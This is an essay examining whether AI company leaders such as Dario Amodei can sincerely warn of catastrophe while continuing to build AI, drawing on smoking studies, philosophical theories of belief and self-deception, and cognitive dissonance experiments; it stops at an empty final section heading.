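# Compartmentalization and motivated reasoning among technologists building dangerous systems

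## AI leaders who warn of catastrophe and keep building

Several people who run artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and they continue to develop it. One of them is Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and one of those building the most capable AI systems. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", his personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

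Anthropic kept building, and a year later Amodei said "We need to slow down" in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. His company was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A September 2026 edition of Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* gave the public's obvious response: "Then why are you racing to build it?" The column added that critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing.

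Both charges are about a state of mind, and other states of mind would fit the same behaviour. A person might sincerely believe a warning and still live and plan as though it were false. He might also have talked himself into believing that building is responsible, or have thought it through and be right. The question is whether someone can mean such a warning and still act as if the risk were low, and what evidence would show it.

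### What a figure like 25 percent means

Some of the apparent contradiction may come from how people interpret the leaders' probability estimates. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some speakers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's phrase is even less specific, and he did not say there was a 25 percent chance that everyone would die. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the phrase as covering badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems" as well as existential risks.

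No one calculates these figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN, in remarks reported by Scribner, that people who offer such estimates are "really just making a wild guess". Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than three years earlier, but also that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

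Axios explained that inside an AI laboratory, a "10 percent" chance of catastrophe can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The two groups do understand the number differently, but that does little to justify continuing to build. An engineer who has no idea whether a plane will fly has about as good a reason to keep passengers off it as one who has calculated a 10 percent chance of a crash.

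### The basic terms, and a smoker

A smoker tells her doctor, and means it, that cigarettes cause lung cancer and that she is at risk. This is her *professed belief*, meaning what she sincerely says, to others or to herself, that she thinks is true. Yet she saves for a retirement she expects to last into her nineties, feels no fear when she lights up, and would be astonished by a bad scan. Her *operative belief*, meaning what she treats as true in her choices, feelings and expectations, is that smoking won't hurt her. A professed belief that conflicts with the same person's operative belief is a *divided belief*. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind can coherently be described this way.

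*Compartmentalization* is one way in which the division could last. She keeps the belief out of the thinking and decisions it bears on, so that the statistics come to mind in the doctor's office and stay away when she buys a pack. (Security agencies use the same word for limiting secrets to the people who need them. That practice is need-to-know secrecy, a separate matter.)

*Motivated reasoning* means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. A smoker, for example, might remember a great-uncle who smoked until he was 95 and search the latest cancer study for flaws. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the psychological research, Kunda (1990) concluded that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for them. Intelligent people working in a technical field with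 few settled facts can presumably construct many such justifications.

According to a long-standing theory in psychology, people feel discomfort, called *cognitive dissonance*, when their beliefs are inconsistent or when a belief conflicts with an act, and they then try to reduce it. A smoker who feels this discomfort could quit, but changing her mind about smoking is easier, and smokers often do that, according to *The effect of negative emotions on smoking craving*.

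*Self-deception* is the broadest of these terms and the most disputed. On the minimal account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a motive or emotion leads a person to adopt and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, and the person may act in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) gives the example of a business owner who sees signs that her company will fail, insists that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. Self-deception in this sense requires a false belief, whereas a person engaged in motivated reasoning can reason badly towards a conclusion that happens to be true. The distinction matters for AI because nobody yet knows which beliefs about its outcome are false.

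Real smokers show most of this. *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers*, a questionnaire study of 186 people in Australia, found that smokers knew as much about the effects of smoking as everyone else. They rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than non-smokers rated theirs, but lower than the average Australian smoker's. They accepted the statistics but partly exempted themselves. A participant in another Australian study, *Knowledge of the signs and symptoms and risk factors of lung cancer*, said, "We know the facts, yet we still smoke."

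Guillaumier, Bonevski and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Exempting Beliefs and Intention to Quit Smoking*, asked 354 smokers seeking help from a Sydney welfare agency whether they agreed with 16 common justifications for smoking. Of these smokers, 47 percent agreed that it is dangerous to walk across the street. About a quarter agreed that the medical evidence is exaggerated, and a similar share agreed that healthy food and exercise can overcome the harm. Only 12 percent said they would rather have a shorter life with the pleasure of smoking than a longer one without it. This last answer differs from the others because a smoker who gives it claims to have accepted the risk and does not dispute it. Most of the sample do not seem to have made that trade, since 82 percent were thinking of quitting within six months.

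A single survey cannot show whether justifications keep people smoking or smoking produces the justifications. Sidhu, Pednekar and colleagues (2022), in *Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India*, followed 1,112 smokers from one survey to the next. The 78 who had quit by the second survey agreed less than before that smoking calmed them or was an important part of their lives, while their beliefs about how dangerous smoking is changed much less. Some reasons for smoking therefore faded once people quit, as one would expect if they were rationalizations. One would expect the same result if these people no longer craved cigarettes and were accurately reporting the change.

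### Four explanations

An executive who warns of catastrophe and keeps building could be doing any of four things.

The most cynical account is *exaggeration for effect*, in which leaders state a higher risk than they believe in order to gain attention, money or influence. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) writes in *Will AI Kill Us All?* that fear can also persuade governments to adopt regulations that rich companies can meet but new competitors cannot.

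Amodei rejects this sort of charge. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" when rivals accused him of wanting to control the industry. A year later he told critics that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). If that accurately describes its lobbying, it counts against LaBossiere's mechanism, but less against Marx's, since a company that asks for restraints on its own product may well impress investors. Marx and LaBossiere both describe how a company can profit from a warning, but the person giving it may still believe it. Showing exaggeration would require some sign that the speaker privately thinks the risk is lower than he or she claims.

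Under the second explanation, *divided belief*, the executive's warning is sincere but has little effect on his daily work. He means it when he gives a probability of catastrophe on a conference stage, but he hires, raises money and makes five-year plans on the assumption that things will go well.

In *motivated reasoning*, the speaker's beliefs are consistent with one another but biased. A founder could lose wealth, reputation and years of work by concluding that it is wrong to continue. The bias could lower the founder's estimate of the risk, so that a sincere estimate of 25 percent should have been higher. It could also leave the estimate unchanged but make the case for continuing seem stronger, for instance by encouraging the belief that the founder's own company is the careful one. Bias can also raise the estimate. People who sell AI have reason to want it to be immensely powerful, and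 might overrate its dangers as a result, which would produce the result Marx describes without anyone lying.

The last explanation is the *considered gamble*, which means accepting a risk one fully believes in because one judges the alternatives worse or the benefits worth it. Anthropic describes itself this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of the values it wants its models to have, concedes that Anthropic's position is "peculiar" but denies that it is a contradiction, calling it "a calculated bet". The bet rests on the *replacement argument* that if we do not build it, someone worse will. The document argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds the same reasoning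 in Amodei's essay and objects to it as a commitment to racing.

Amodei's 25 percent is a forecast for a world that includes Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the company raises or lowers the risk. In one hypothetical case, the chance of disaster would be 27 percent if Anthropic closed, because less careful firms would take its place. The company would then lower the risk by two points by continuing, and a builder could consistently believe the 25 percent and keep building. In another, Anthropic's presence speeds up everyone else, and the chance would be 20 percent without it. Continuing would then add five points. Whether building reduces the danger therefore depends on the risk if the company stopped, which is harder to estimate than the risk if it continues, and which a builder has a strong motive to overestimate.

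| Explanation | What it claims about the speaker's mind | Is the warning sincere? |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration for effect | The speaker privately puts the risk lower than the stated figure | No, at least as to its size |
| Divided belief | The speaker accepts the risk when asked, but chooses, feels and expects as if it were low | Yes |
| Motivated reasoning | The speaker's wishes have biased the estimate of the risk, or the case for continuing | Yes, though the estimate may be off |
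| Considered gamble | The speaker believes in the full risk and judges that stopping would be worse or would forgo too much | Yes |

The explanations in the table can combine. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help sell the product, "intentional or not", and that real alarm and advertising can coexist. A speaker who honestly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, the range Scribner gives for Amodei, could choose to tell a particular audience 25 percent without lying. And someone who took a gamble soberly might use motivated reasoning to keep defending it after the facts that justified it have changed.

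### The company and its chief executive

Companies, rather than individual leaders, take most of the actions that seem to contradict the warnings. At Anthropic, many people share in the decisions to train models, sign contracts and raise capital, all under pressure from investors and competitors. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as "central to our mission", arguing that it pays for research on frontier models and brings influence over policy and industry norms. Once a company has adopted that view, nearly any profitable step can count as a step for safety, so it is hard to name a business decision that would prove its leaders don't believe what they say.

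Amodei has said that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Quartz read his January 2026 essay as arguing that the prize is too large for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. If that is so, the company's pace is weak evidence of what he believes, just as smoking another cigarette is weak evidence that an addicted smoker doesn't want to quit. The comparison shouldn't excuse too much, since a chief executive can resign or refuse a particular deal, and Amodei helped found the company whose momentum now constrains him. But inferences about his beliefs should rest on choices he controls, and spending on data centres is a poor example. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deceive itself, as distinct from the people in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia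 of Philosophy.

### How far to trust a warning or a reassurance

A warning can be true even if the person giving it is insincere. Amodei complained in 2025 that everyone assumes optimists and doomers are exaggerating, while nobody asks "what if they're right?" Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) took this remark as its theme. Sincerity still matters because outsiders have to rely on testimony. Axios noted that the large laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them. Their warnings are therefore often about progress that legislators cannot inspect. When an Anthropic researcher's resignation brought the subject to Washington in September 2026, senators who had never seen the systems had to decide how much to trust people who had.

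How much weight to give these warnings depends on how one explains the leaders' behavior. A legislator who suspects exaggeration should discount the stated risk and look for evidence from people with no commercial interest. If the leaders' beliefs are divided, the warning still deserves to be taken seriously, but it is no comfort that well-informed people go on having children and buying houses near their laboratories. Motivated reasoning casts most doubt on the reassuring claims, such as that this company is the safe one, because the speaker most needs those to be true. If the leaders are making a considered gamble, the listener can take the warning at face value and question the premises, above all whether someone worse really would build the technology. Consent is also a bigger problem for AI leaders than for a smoker, who mainly risks her own lungs.

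## Whether a person can sincerely say one thing and act on another

Whether an executive can have a divided belief depends on what it takes to believe something, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that a person whose words and conduct conflict believes what she says. Others hold that she believes whatever she acts on, and others say there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes what she says.

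An engineer at an AI company tells a seminar that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing most people within thirty years. She isn't showing off, and she can defend the figure. That evening she plans a pension she will start to draw in thirty years.

So far, her saving does not conflict with her estimate, which gives her an 80 percent chance of needing the money. If $1,000 grows at 5 percent a year, it becomes about $4,300 in thirty years. A 20 percent chance that nobody will be there to spend it lowers the expected value to about $3,460, roughly the same reduction as if the fund returned 4.2 percent a year instead of 5. A person who fully believes in a 20 percent risk should save a little less, or about the same.

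Suppose also that her spreadsheet accounts for inflation, a fund fee of half a percent a year and the early heart attacks in her family, but not for AI. By her own estimate, AI lowers the expected value of her savings more than the fee does. She would save the same amount if her figure were 2 percent or 40 percent, and she feels no unease as she types. Her professed belief is 20 percent, but her operative belief seems to be close to zero.

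### Between believing and not believing

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes several people like her. Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism, sincerely judges that death is not bad and can recite the arguments, yet he trembles on the battlefield and takes care to stay alive. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is surprised when one of them writes a good essay. Either of them could be aware of this mismatch and want to change.

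What a person believes when their words and actions conflict depends on what a belief is. Schwitzgebel treats belief as a cluster of dispositions to say certain things, draw certain conclusions, and act and feel in certain ways. The idea goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. Most believers have nearly all of the relevant dispositions. When someone has only some of them, it is not quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares such a person to a computer that runs well except after a print job. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation.

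A person can believe something without having every disposition that usually goes with that belief. Ryle's skater, who believes the ice is thin, might not warn others because he would enjoy watching them fall in. Schwitzgebel accepts such excuses but insists on a limit, since otherwise one could credit anybody with any belief and explain away all the evidence against it.

On this view the engineer is somewhere between believing and not believing her 20 percent estimate. Saying that she really believes 10 percent would not explain her behavior, because someone who believed that would have given the seminar a lower number and put something in the spreadsheet. Schwitzgebel argues more generally that a single number often cannot describe such people, because they can fall short of full belief in many different respects.

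A person who says one thing and acts on another can still be sincere. Schwitzgebel has to reject the view, held by some philosophers, that nobody can sincerely assert what they don't believe. One alternative he mentions is that sincerity requires only a judgment, meaning that the claim strikes the speaker as true when she considers it.

Schwitzgebel's case is partly practical. If people count as believing whatever they sincerely say, they can take a "noxiously comfortable" view of themselves. Schwitzgebel says that family matters more than work, but he leaves early for the office, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. His best answer to whether he really believes what he says about family is "kind of". A later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, defends the same standard, that a person fully believes something only if she lives by it. That seems a fair standard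 for someone whose warnings concern other people's lives. But it doesn't explain why the engineer's words and actions differ. Forgetfulness, habit and wishful thinking could each leave the engineer between believing and not believing.

### The glass walkway

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, distinguishes belief more sharply from everything else that moves people. Gendler's example is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who walk out on it must believe that it will hold, or they would stay off, but many are frightened anyway. Gendler says they also have an *alief*, a cluster of associations that a situation sets off automatically, combining an image, a feeling and a readiness to move. On the walkway, the alief's content is roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

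Alief differs from doubt. Gendler imagines having to cross a glass bridge to save her child. She would cross, certain of reaching the other side, but she would still shudder. Alief also doesn't require any thought that the danger is real. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues had people watch an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then had them stick a label reading "not sodium cyanide, not poison" on one. People were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from that bottle, although the label was true and they had put it there themselves.

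Some of Gendler's other evidence is now in doubt. She relied on experiments by John Bargh and colleagues in which people who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked more slowly to the lift. In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues timed walkers with infrared sensors and found slowing only when they had led the experimenters to expect it. The walkway example doesn't depend on that result, but Gendler's larger claim that alief governs much of ordinary behaviour loses some of its support.

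The engineer's case is the reverse, because she believes in a danger but feels safe. Gendler retells a story from David Hume that may explain her calm. The general Themistocles had a secret plan to make Athens master of the sea by burning the other Greek fleets. The Athenians heard only that the plan was highly advantageous and unjust, and they unanimously rejected it. Hume thought the details would have tempted them far more. "A 20 percent chance of catastrophe" is just as general, and the engineer's daily surroundings look the same as ever. If that is why she is calm, repeating the number won't alarm her, but a realistic film of the catastrophe might.

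Alief explains the engineer's pension planning less well. Alief makes people flinch, or reach for a wallet they know they left at home, whereas the engineer spends an hour reasoning from the premise that she will grow old. Gendler recognises a belief by what a person says when asked, how she would bet, what she infers and what her overall conduct suggests. These signs agree for the people on the walkway but not for the engineer. Schwitzgebel draws the same contrast in a note between a man trembling on a glass floor, who departs from his belief only narrowly, and Juliet, who departs from hers even in her judgments about particular students.

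Gendler also treats self-deception as a kind of pretence. Doggett's *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler* quotes her as writing that this pretence "largely plays the role normally played by belief". The engineer might believe her figure but spend the evening pretending, without quite noticing, that it doesn't apply.

### Separate maps

A simpler proposal is that the engineer's confidence changes, from 20 percent in the seminar to almost nothing at home. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the view that confidence may depend heavily on context. Schwitzgebel objects that people have beliefs about matters they aren't thinking of. The shifting view doesn't specify what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn with no one in sight.

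Theories of a fragmented mind avoid this by letting a person hold both views all along and use them on different occasions. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), described his own inconsistent beliefs about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, points out that nobody with such beliefs behaves as if the town were geometrically impossible. Egan borrows the image of an atlas, from which a person selects one consistent map on the street and another on the train.

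Different sets of a person's beliefs can guide different things the person does at the same moment. Egan adapts the example of a chess player who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. Evidence may also change some of these sets of beliefs and not others. When a thunderstorm knocked out the power at the house of one of Egan's friends, the television went dark, and the friend, a capable philosopher, went upstairs to check email on the computer.

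Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make the idea more exact with what they call an access table, which lists the information a person can use in each kind of situation. They imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. To call her uncertain would be wrong, because she never hesitates. To call her confused is true but leaves too much out, since a second witness might do the reverse. A table records which kind of confusion she has. The engineer's might look like this:

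| Situation | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks her about the risk from AI | A 20 percent chance of catastrophe within thirty years |
| She decides how much to save | Inflation, fees, her family's health (nothing about AI) |

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo describe a person with a table that lists a separate set of probabilities for each situation. In each situation, the person chooses whatever has the highest expected value on that set. A dollar saved has 80% of its normal expected value on the probabilities she uses in the seminar, and its full value on those she uses at home. She is reasonable in both places, and her mistake is never bringing the two sets together. Elga and Rayo follow Schwitzgebel in ascribing a belief to her only when the table produces enough of the behavior that ordinarily goes with it, so they don't conclude that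 she believes everything in every row.

The risk is that one can explain any behavior by inventing another fragment. Egan calls this an urgent open problem, and Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in a table must be broad enough to form a pattern. If the engineer's dividing line runs between professional talk and household money, we should expect her to ignore AI in decisions about her mortgage and her children's school fees too. If she ignores AI when planning her pension but buys a remote farm in case of disaster, the line was drawn in the wrong place.

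Egan also argues that fragmentation can be useful. If a philosophy class convinces a student that nothing causes anything, the student is better off setting that belief aside when playing billiards. Someone constantly aware of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe might not function well either. But nobody can live by the belief that nothing causes anything, while the engineer could act on her belief by changing one cell of a spreadsheet.

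A reminder should be enough to correct this innocent kind of fragmentation. Egan's friend only had to flip the computer's switch to see the mistake. If a colleague looks at the spreadsheet and says "you left out AI", the engineer should recognize the mistake and fix it. She might still leave it out again next month, like Schwitzgebel's forgetful driver Ben, who reads that a bridge has closed, heads for it the next morning, and does the same the day after. But if she agrees with her colleague and changes nothing, forgetting is no longer a good explanation. Compartmentalization involves *keeping* a belief away from decisions, and a fragmented memory gives her no motive to do that.

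### Beliefs that belong to a group

In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), Neil Van Leeuwen argues that the word "belief" covers two different attitudes. A factual belief, such as that the stove is hot, guides a person in every setting, supplies premises for the rest of her thinking, and gives way to evidence whether she likes it or not. A *religious credence* guides her mainly in particular settings, such as worship or a funeral. She can elaborate it freely, defers to special authorities about it, and thinks it virtuous to live up to it. Van Leeuwen draws on research in Madagascar by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris, who told villagers a story about a dead man and asked which of his faculties still worked. The villagers thought more faculties survived when the story mentioned his tomb than when it described his corpse in a hospital.

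Among the engineer's colleagues, giving a high figure may show that she is serious and belongs, and she may mean it much as people mean a creed. At home she has no reason to give it, so being reminded of it while she works on the spreadsheet might seem out of place to her.

Neil Levy replied in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that many ordinary factual beliefs also depend on context. Ben's belief about the bridge is one, so an estimate the engineer ignores at home could still be a factual belief. Whether it responds to evidence is a better test. If she lowers it to 12 percent after a good safety result, or raises it after a bad one, she is treating it as a fact about the world. If it stays at 20 percent for years and changes only when a respected colleague revises theirs, Van Leeuwen's description fits her better.

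### Self-deception with and without a divided mind

Fear could also lead someone to leave the figure out of the spreadsheet. In *Deception and Division* (1986), Donald Davidson imagines Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows that the evidence as a whole points to another failure, but the thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes he will pass. Davidson holds that the painful belief remains and sustains the pleasant one. Since Carlos could hardly accept both beliefs side by side, Davidson infers a boundary between parts of his mind.

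Alfred Mele thinks this makes self-deception too much like lying. A liar knows the truth and intends to hide it, which is hard to do to oneself. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), Mele argues that ordinary self-deception requires neither the knowledge nor the intention. On his account, a person deceives herself if her wishes bias how she handles evidence, she forms a false belief as a result, and the evidence she has favours the opposite conclusion. One of Mele's examples is an author who hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his paper, reads the referees' comments and decides that they misunderstood it, without ever believing that the paper is bad.

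On Davidson's theory, the engineer believes the danger is real, and this belief drives her to protect a picture of a normal old age. Protecting it should take effort, and the belief should sometimes show, as irritation when the subject comes up or sudden dread at night. If Mele is right, she may feel no strain. Bias could have lowered her estimate, so that she honestly arrives at 20 percent when the evidence she has seen supports 40. That alone wouldn't explain the spreadsheet, because a 20 percent risk still belongs in the plan. But wishes also affect what people attend to, and she may find it more pleasant to think about fees. Or she may expect the disaster to spare her family, like the Australian smokers who rated their own danger below the average smoker's.

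Mele's explanation is simpler, and it should be the default for someone who reasons her way to comfort and stays there. Davidson's requires extra assumptions, which are justified only if she shows signs of knowing what she is avoiding, such as closing her laptop whenever her husband mentions work. Schwitzgebel observes that writers on self-deception split into much the same camps as writers on belief, and he prefers to treat the self-deceived, too, as somewhere between believing and not believing.

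None of these philosophers discusses the engineer, so the predictions below are inferences from their theories.

| Account | Feelings that evening | Planning | When a colleague points out the omission | Is "20 percent" sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-between belief | Mostly calm, with some worry | Reflects the risk in some decisions and ignores it in others | She changes slowly and with effort | Yes, as a judgment |
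| Belief with a conflicting alief | Calm, because nothing around her looks dangerous | Habits ignore the risk, but careful plans should include it | She corrects the plan and stays calm | Yes, and she believes it |
| Fragmented belief | Calm, because the figure isn't in use | Sensible, given what she has in mind | She corrects it at once, and may forget next time | Yes |
| Group credence | Earnest at work, calm at home | Ignores the figure | She finds the remark out of place | Yes, as a commitment |
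| Self-deception, divided mind | Calm that takes effort, with moments of dread | Steers around the subject | She gets irritated or changes the subject | Yes, though she also believes the opposite |
| Self-deception, biased evidence | Reassured | Rests on the hopeful reading | She argues that it makes no difference | Yes, though bias may have shaped the figure |

The engineer could be sincere in every row of the table, so proof that someone means a warning doesn't show which kind of mind they have. How she responds to the colleague is better evidence, though being irritable on one evening wouldn't be enough to decide.

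### Whether action alone settles what someone believes

A sceptic may object that the engineer shows what she really believes by planning to be alive in thirty years, whatever she says. Some philosophers also define belief through action. Gendler reports Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that belief has seemed tied to both speech and action, but that people whose words and actions conflict show that only one of these ties can be essential. He rejects the view that it is speech. David Hunter, whom Schwitzgebel discusses, describes people as *alienated* from some of their beliefs. They judge a belief to be false but still hold it, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that she didn't.

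If forced to choose, Schwitzgebel would say that Juliet holds the racist belief, because her students mainly need to know how she will treat them. People affected by AI have a similar interest in what its builders will do.

But what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe, as Stalnaker's definition makes clear. Elga and Rayo can use an access table to predict what someone will do only if they also know what that person wants. An engineer who fully believes the 20 percent estimate might save the full amount because she watched her grandmother grow old in poverty. Another who puts the risk at zero might save nothing because she prefers holidays. Likewise, if action alone determined belief, it would be hard to distinguish an executive who builds AI as a considered gamble from one who sees no risk.

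Habit weakens the inference further. If her employer enrolled her in the pension scheme on her first day, we can't infer her expectations from her contributions. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025), a psychology paper, argues that earlier theories had not explained when a particular belief influences behaviour, although laypeople tend to assume that beliefs drive it.

Speech is also a form of action. The engineer defends her figure, corrects colleagues who misstate it and draws conclusions from it at work. A theory of belief based on action needs some reason to count her spreadsheet and ignore this other behavior. Schwitzgebel raises this objection against Hunter, arguing that a person who rejects a belief as false already lacks some of the dispositions that make up believing it, so she at most half believes it.

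One could answer by looking only at important choices. The philosopher H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders until they are about to miss a train, and then walk under one without a qualm. Price concluded that they had only half believed in the bad luck. Gendler grants that high stakes and bets often bring belief and behaviour into line, but thinks that one can always make them match if one is free to redescribe both. Her glass bridge example is an exception to Price's pattern, since she would cross the bridge for her child but still hesitate.

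Even so, a choice that is deliberate, requires sacrifice and is hard to explain by other motives is much better evidence than a pension. The engineer couldn't collect on an ordinary bet on catastrophe, but she could take the money first. Suppose someone who thinks her 20 percent estimate is absurd offers to lend her $1,000 for thirty years. At 5 percent interest, she would normally owe about $4,300 at the end. If she believes her estimate, she should be willing to owe up to about $5,400, because she expects a one-in-five chance of never having to repay it. If she refuses, she may not believe her estimate, or she may just hate debt.

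## What experiments show about cognitive dissonance and motivated reasoning

The theories of belief describe what the engineer's mind might be like, but not how it got that way. Psychologists have studied two processes that could explain this. In cognitive dissonance, a person acts first and then adjusts her beliefs to fit what she has done. In motivated reasoning, she wants to reach a particular conclusion and reasons toward it. Either could affect someone who has spent ten years building AI, but the evidence for dissonance has recently become weaker.

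### One dollar or twenty

In the best-known dissonance experiment, described in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male students at Stanford do deliberately boring tasks for an hour. The students spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. Afterwards the experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant hadn't turned up, and offered them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. A control group did the tasks but wasn't asked to tell anyone they were fun.

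An interviewer who didn't know which group each was in then asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Each group had 20 students.

| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told nobody | −0.45 |
| Said it was fun for $20 | −0.05 |
| Said it was fun for $1 | +1.35 |

The students who earned less liked the tasks more. According to Festinger, a student who found the tasks dull but called them fun holds two thoughts that don't fit together, and twenty dollars is a better reason for having said it than one dollar. Festinger and Carlsmith wrote that total dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that clashes with the statement and C is the sum of everything that supports having made it. A bigger payment raises C, so the fraction falls. On this account, the one-dollar students had more discomfort to relieve, and since they couldn't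 take back what they had said, they decided that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

If this is right, an AI company founder whose shares are worth billions has relatively little need to persuade himself that building is safe, because the money already gives him a strong reason to build. A researcher who took a pay cut to join should feel more pressure to believe that it is safe.

But the experiment is a weak basis for such a prediction. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of 11 of their 71 students, seven of them from the one-dollar group. Of those seven, two told the waiting woman that the tasks were boring, one refused to be hired, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain everything later. These four may well have been the hardest to persuade, in which case excluding them made the one-dollar group look more enthusiastic than it was.

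### The 2024 replication

Later researchers mostly varied whether people felt free to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, telling some that they could refuse and instructing others to write it. According to the theory, people who agreed to write the essay should feel more dissonance and change their minds more than those who were instructed to, because they can't blame the experimenter for it.

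Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this kind of experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect with only ten students in each group. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis, after excluding, among others, those who had guessed the study's purpose and those who were about to leave their university.

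In most laboratories, experimenters told the students that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. They reminded one group that taking part was voluntary, and those students agreed aloud and signed a form. They simply told a second group to write the arguments. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Most of the students had rated the fee increase at least a week earlier, and everyone rated it after writing.

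| | Free to refuse, argued for higher fees | Told to argue for higher fees | Free to refuse, wrote on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

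The reminder made students feel freer to decline, but it made no significant difference to their opinions. Arguing for higher fees did shift opinions, whether or not the students felt free to decline. On a nine-point scale, those who argued moved about one point towards supporting the increase, roughly half a point more than those who wrote on other topics, but they still strongly opposed it.

That half point could come from dissonance. Students who argued against their own view reported more conflict and discomfort than the others, as the theory predicts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said the result "tends to support the core hypothesis." But the students may have persuaded themselves without any discomfort, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may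 come across a good one. Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule this out. They also found that, among students who freely argued for higher fees, those who felt most conflicted ended up supporting them least. If discomfort drove the change, one might expect the opposite, although committed opponents of higher fees would presumably feel more conflicted about writing the essay and be less willing to change their minds.

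Chief executives of AI companies spend much of their time telling investors, recruits and legislators why their company should exist. On either explanation, this should make them somewhat more convinced of it. The views of a press officer who repeats the same case on instruction should shift as much as those of the founder who wrote it. We don't know how much years of making this case would change anyone's views, since the students wrote for only five minutes about something they could soon forget.

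### What the critics said

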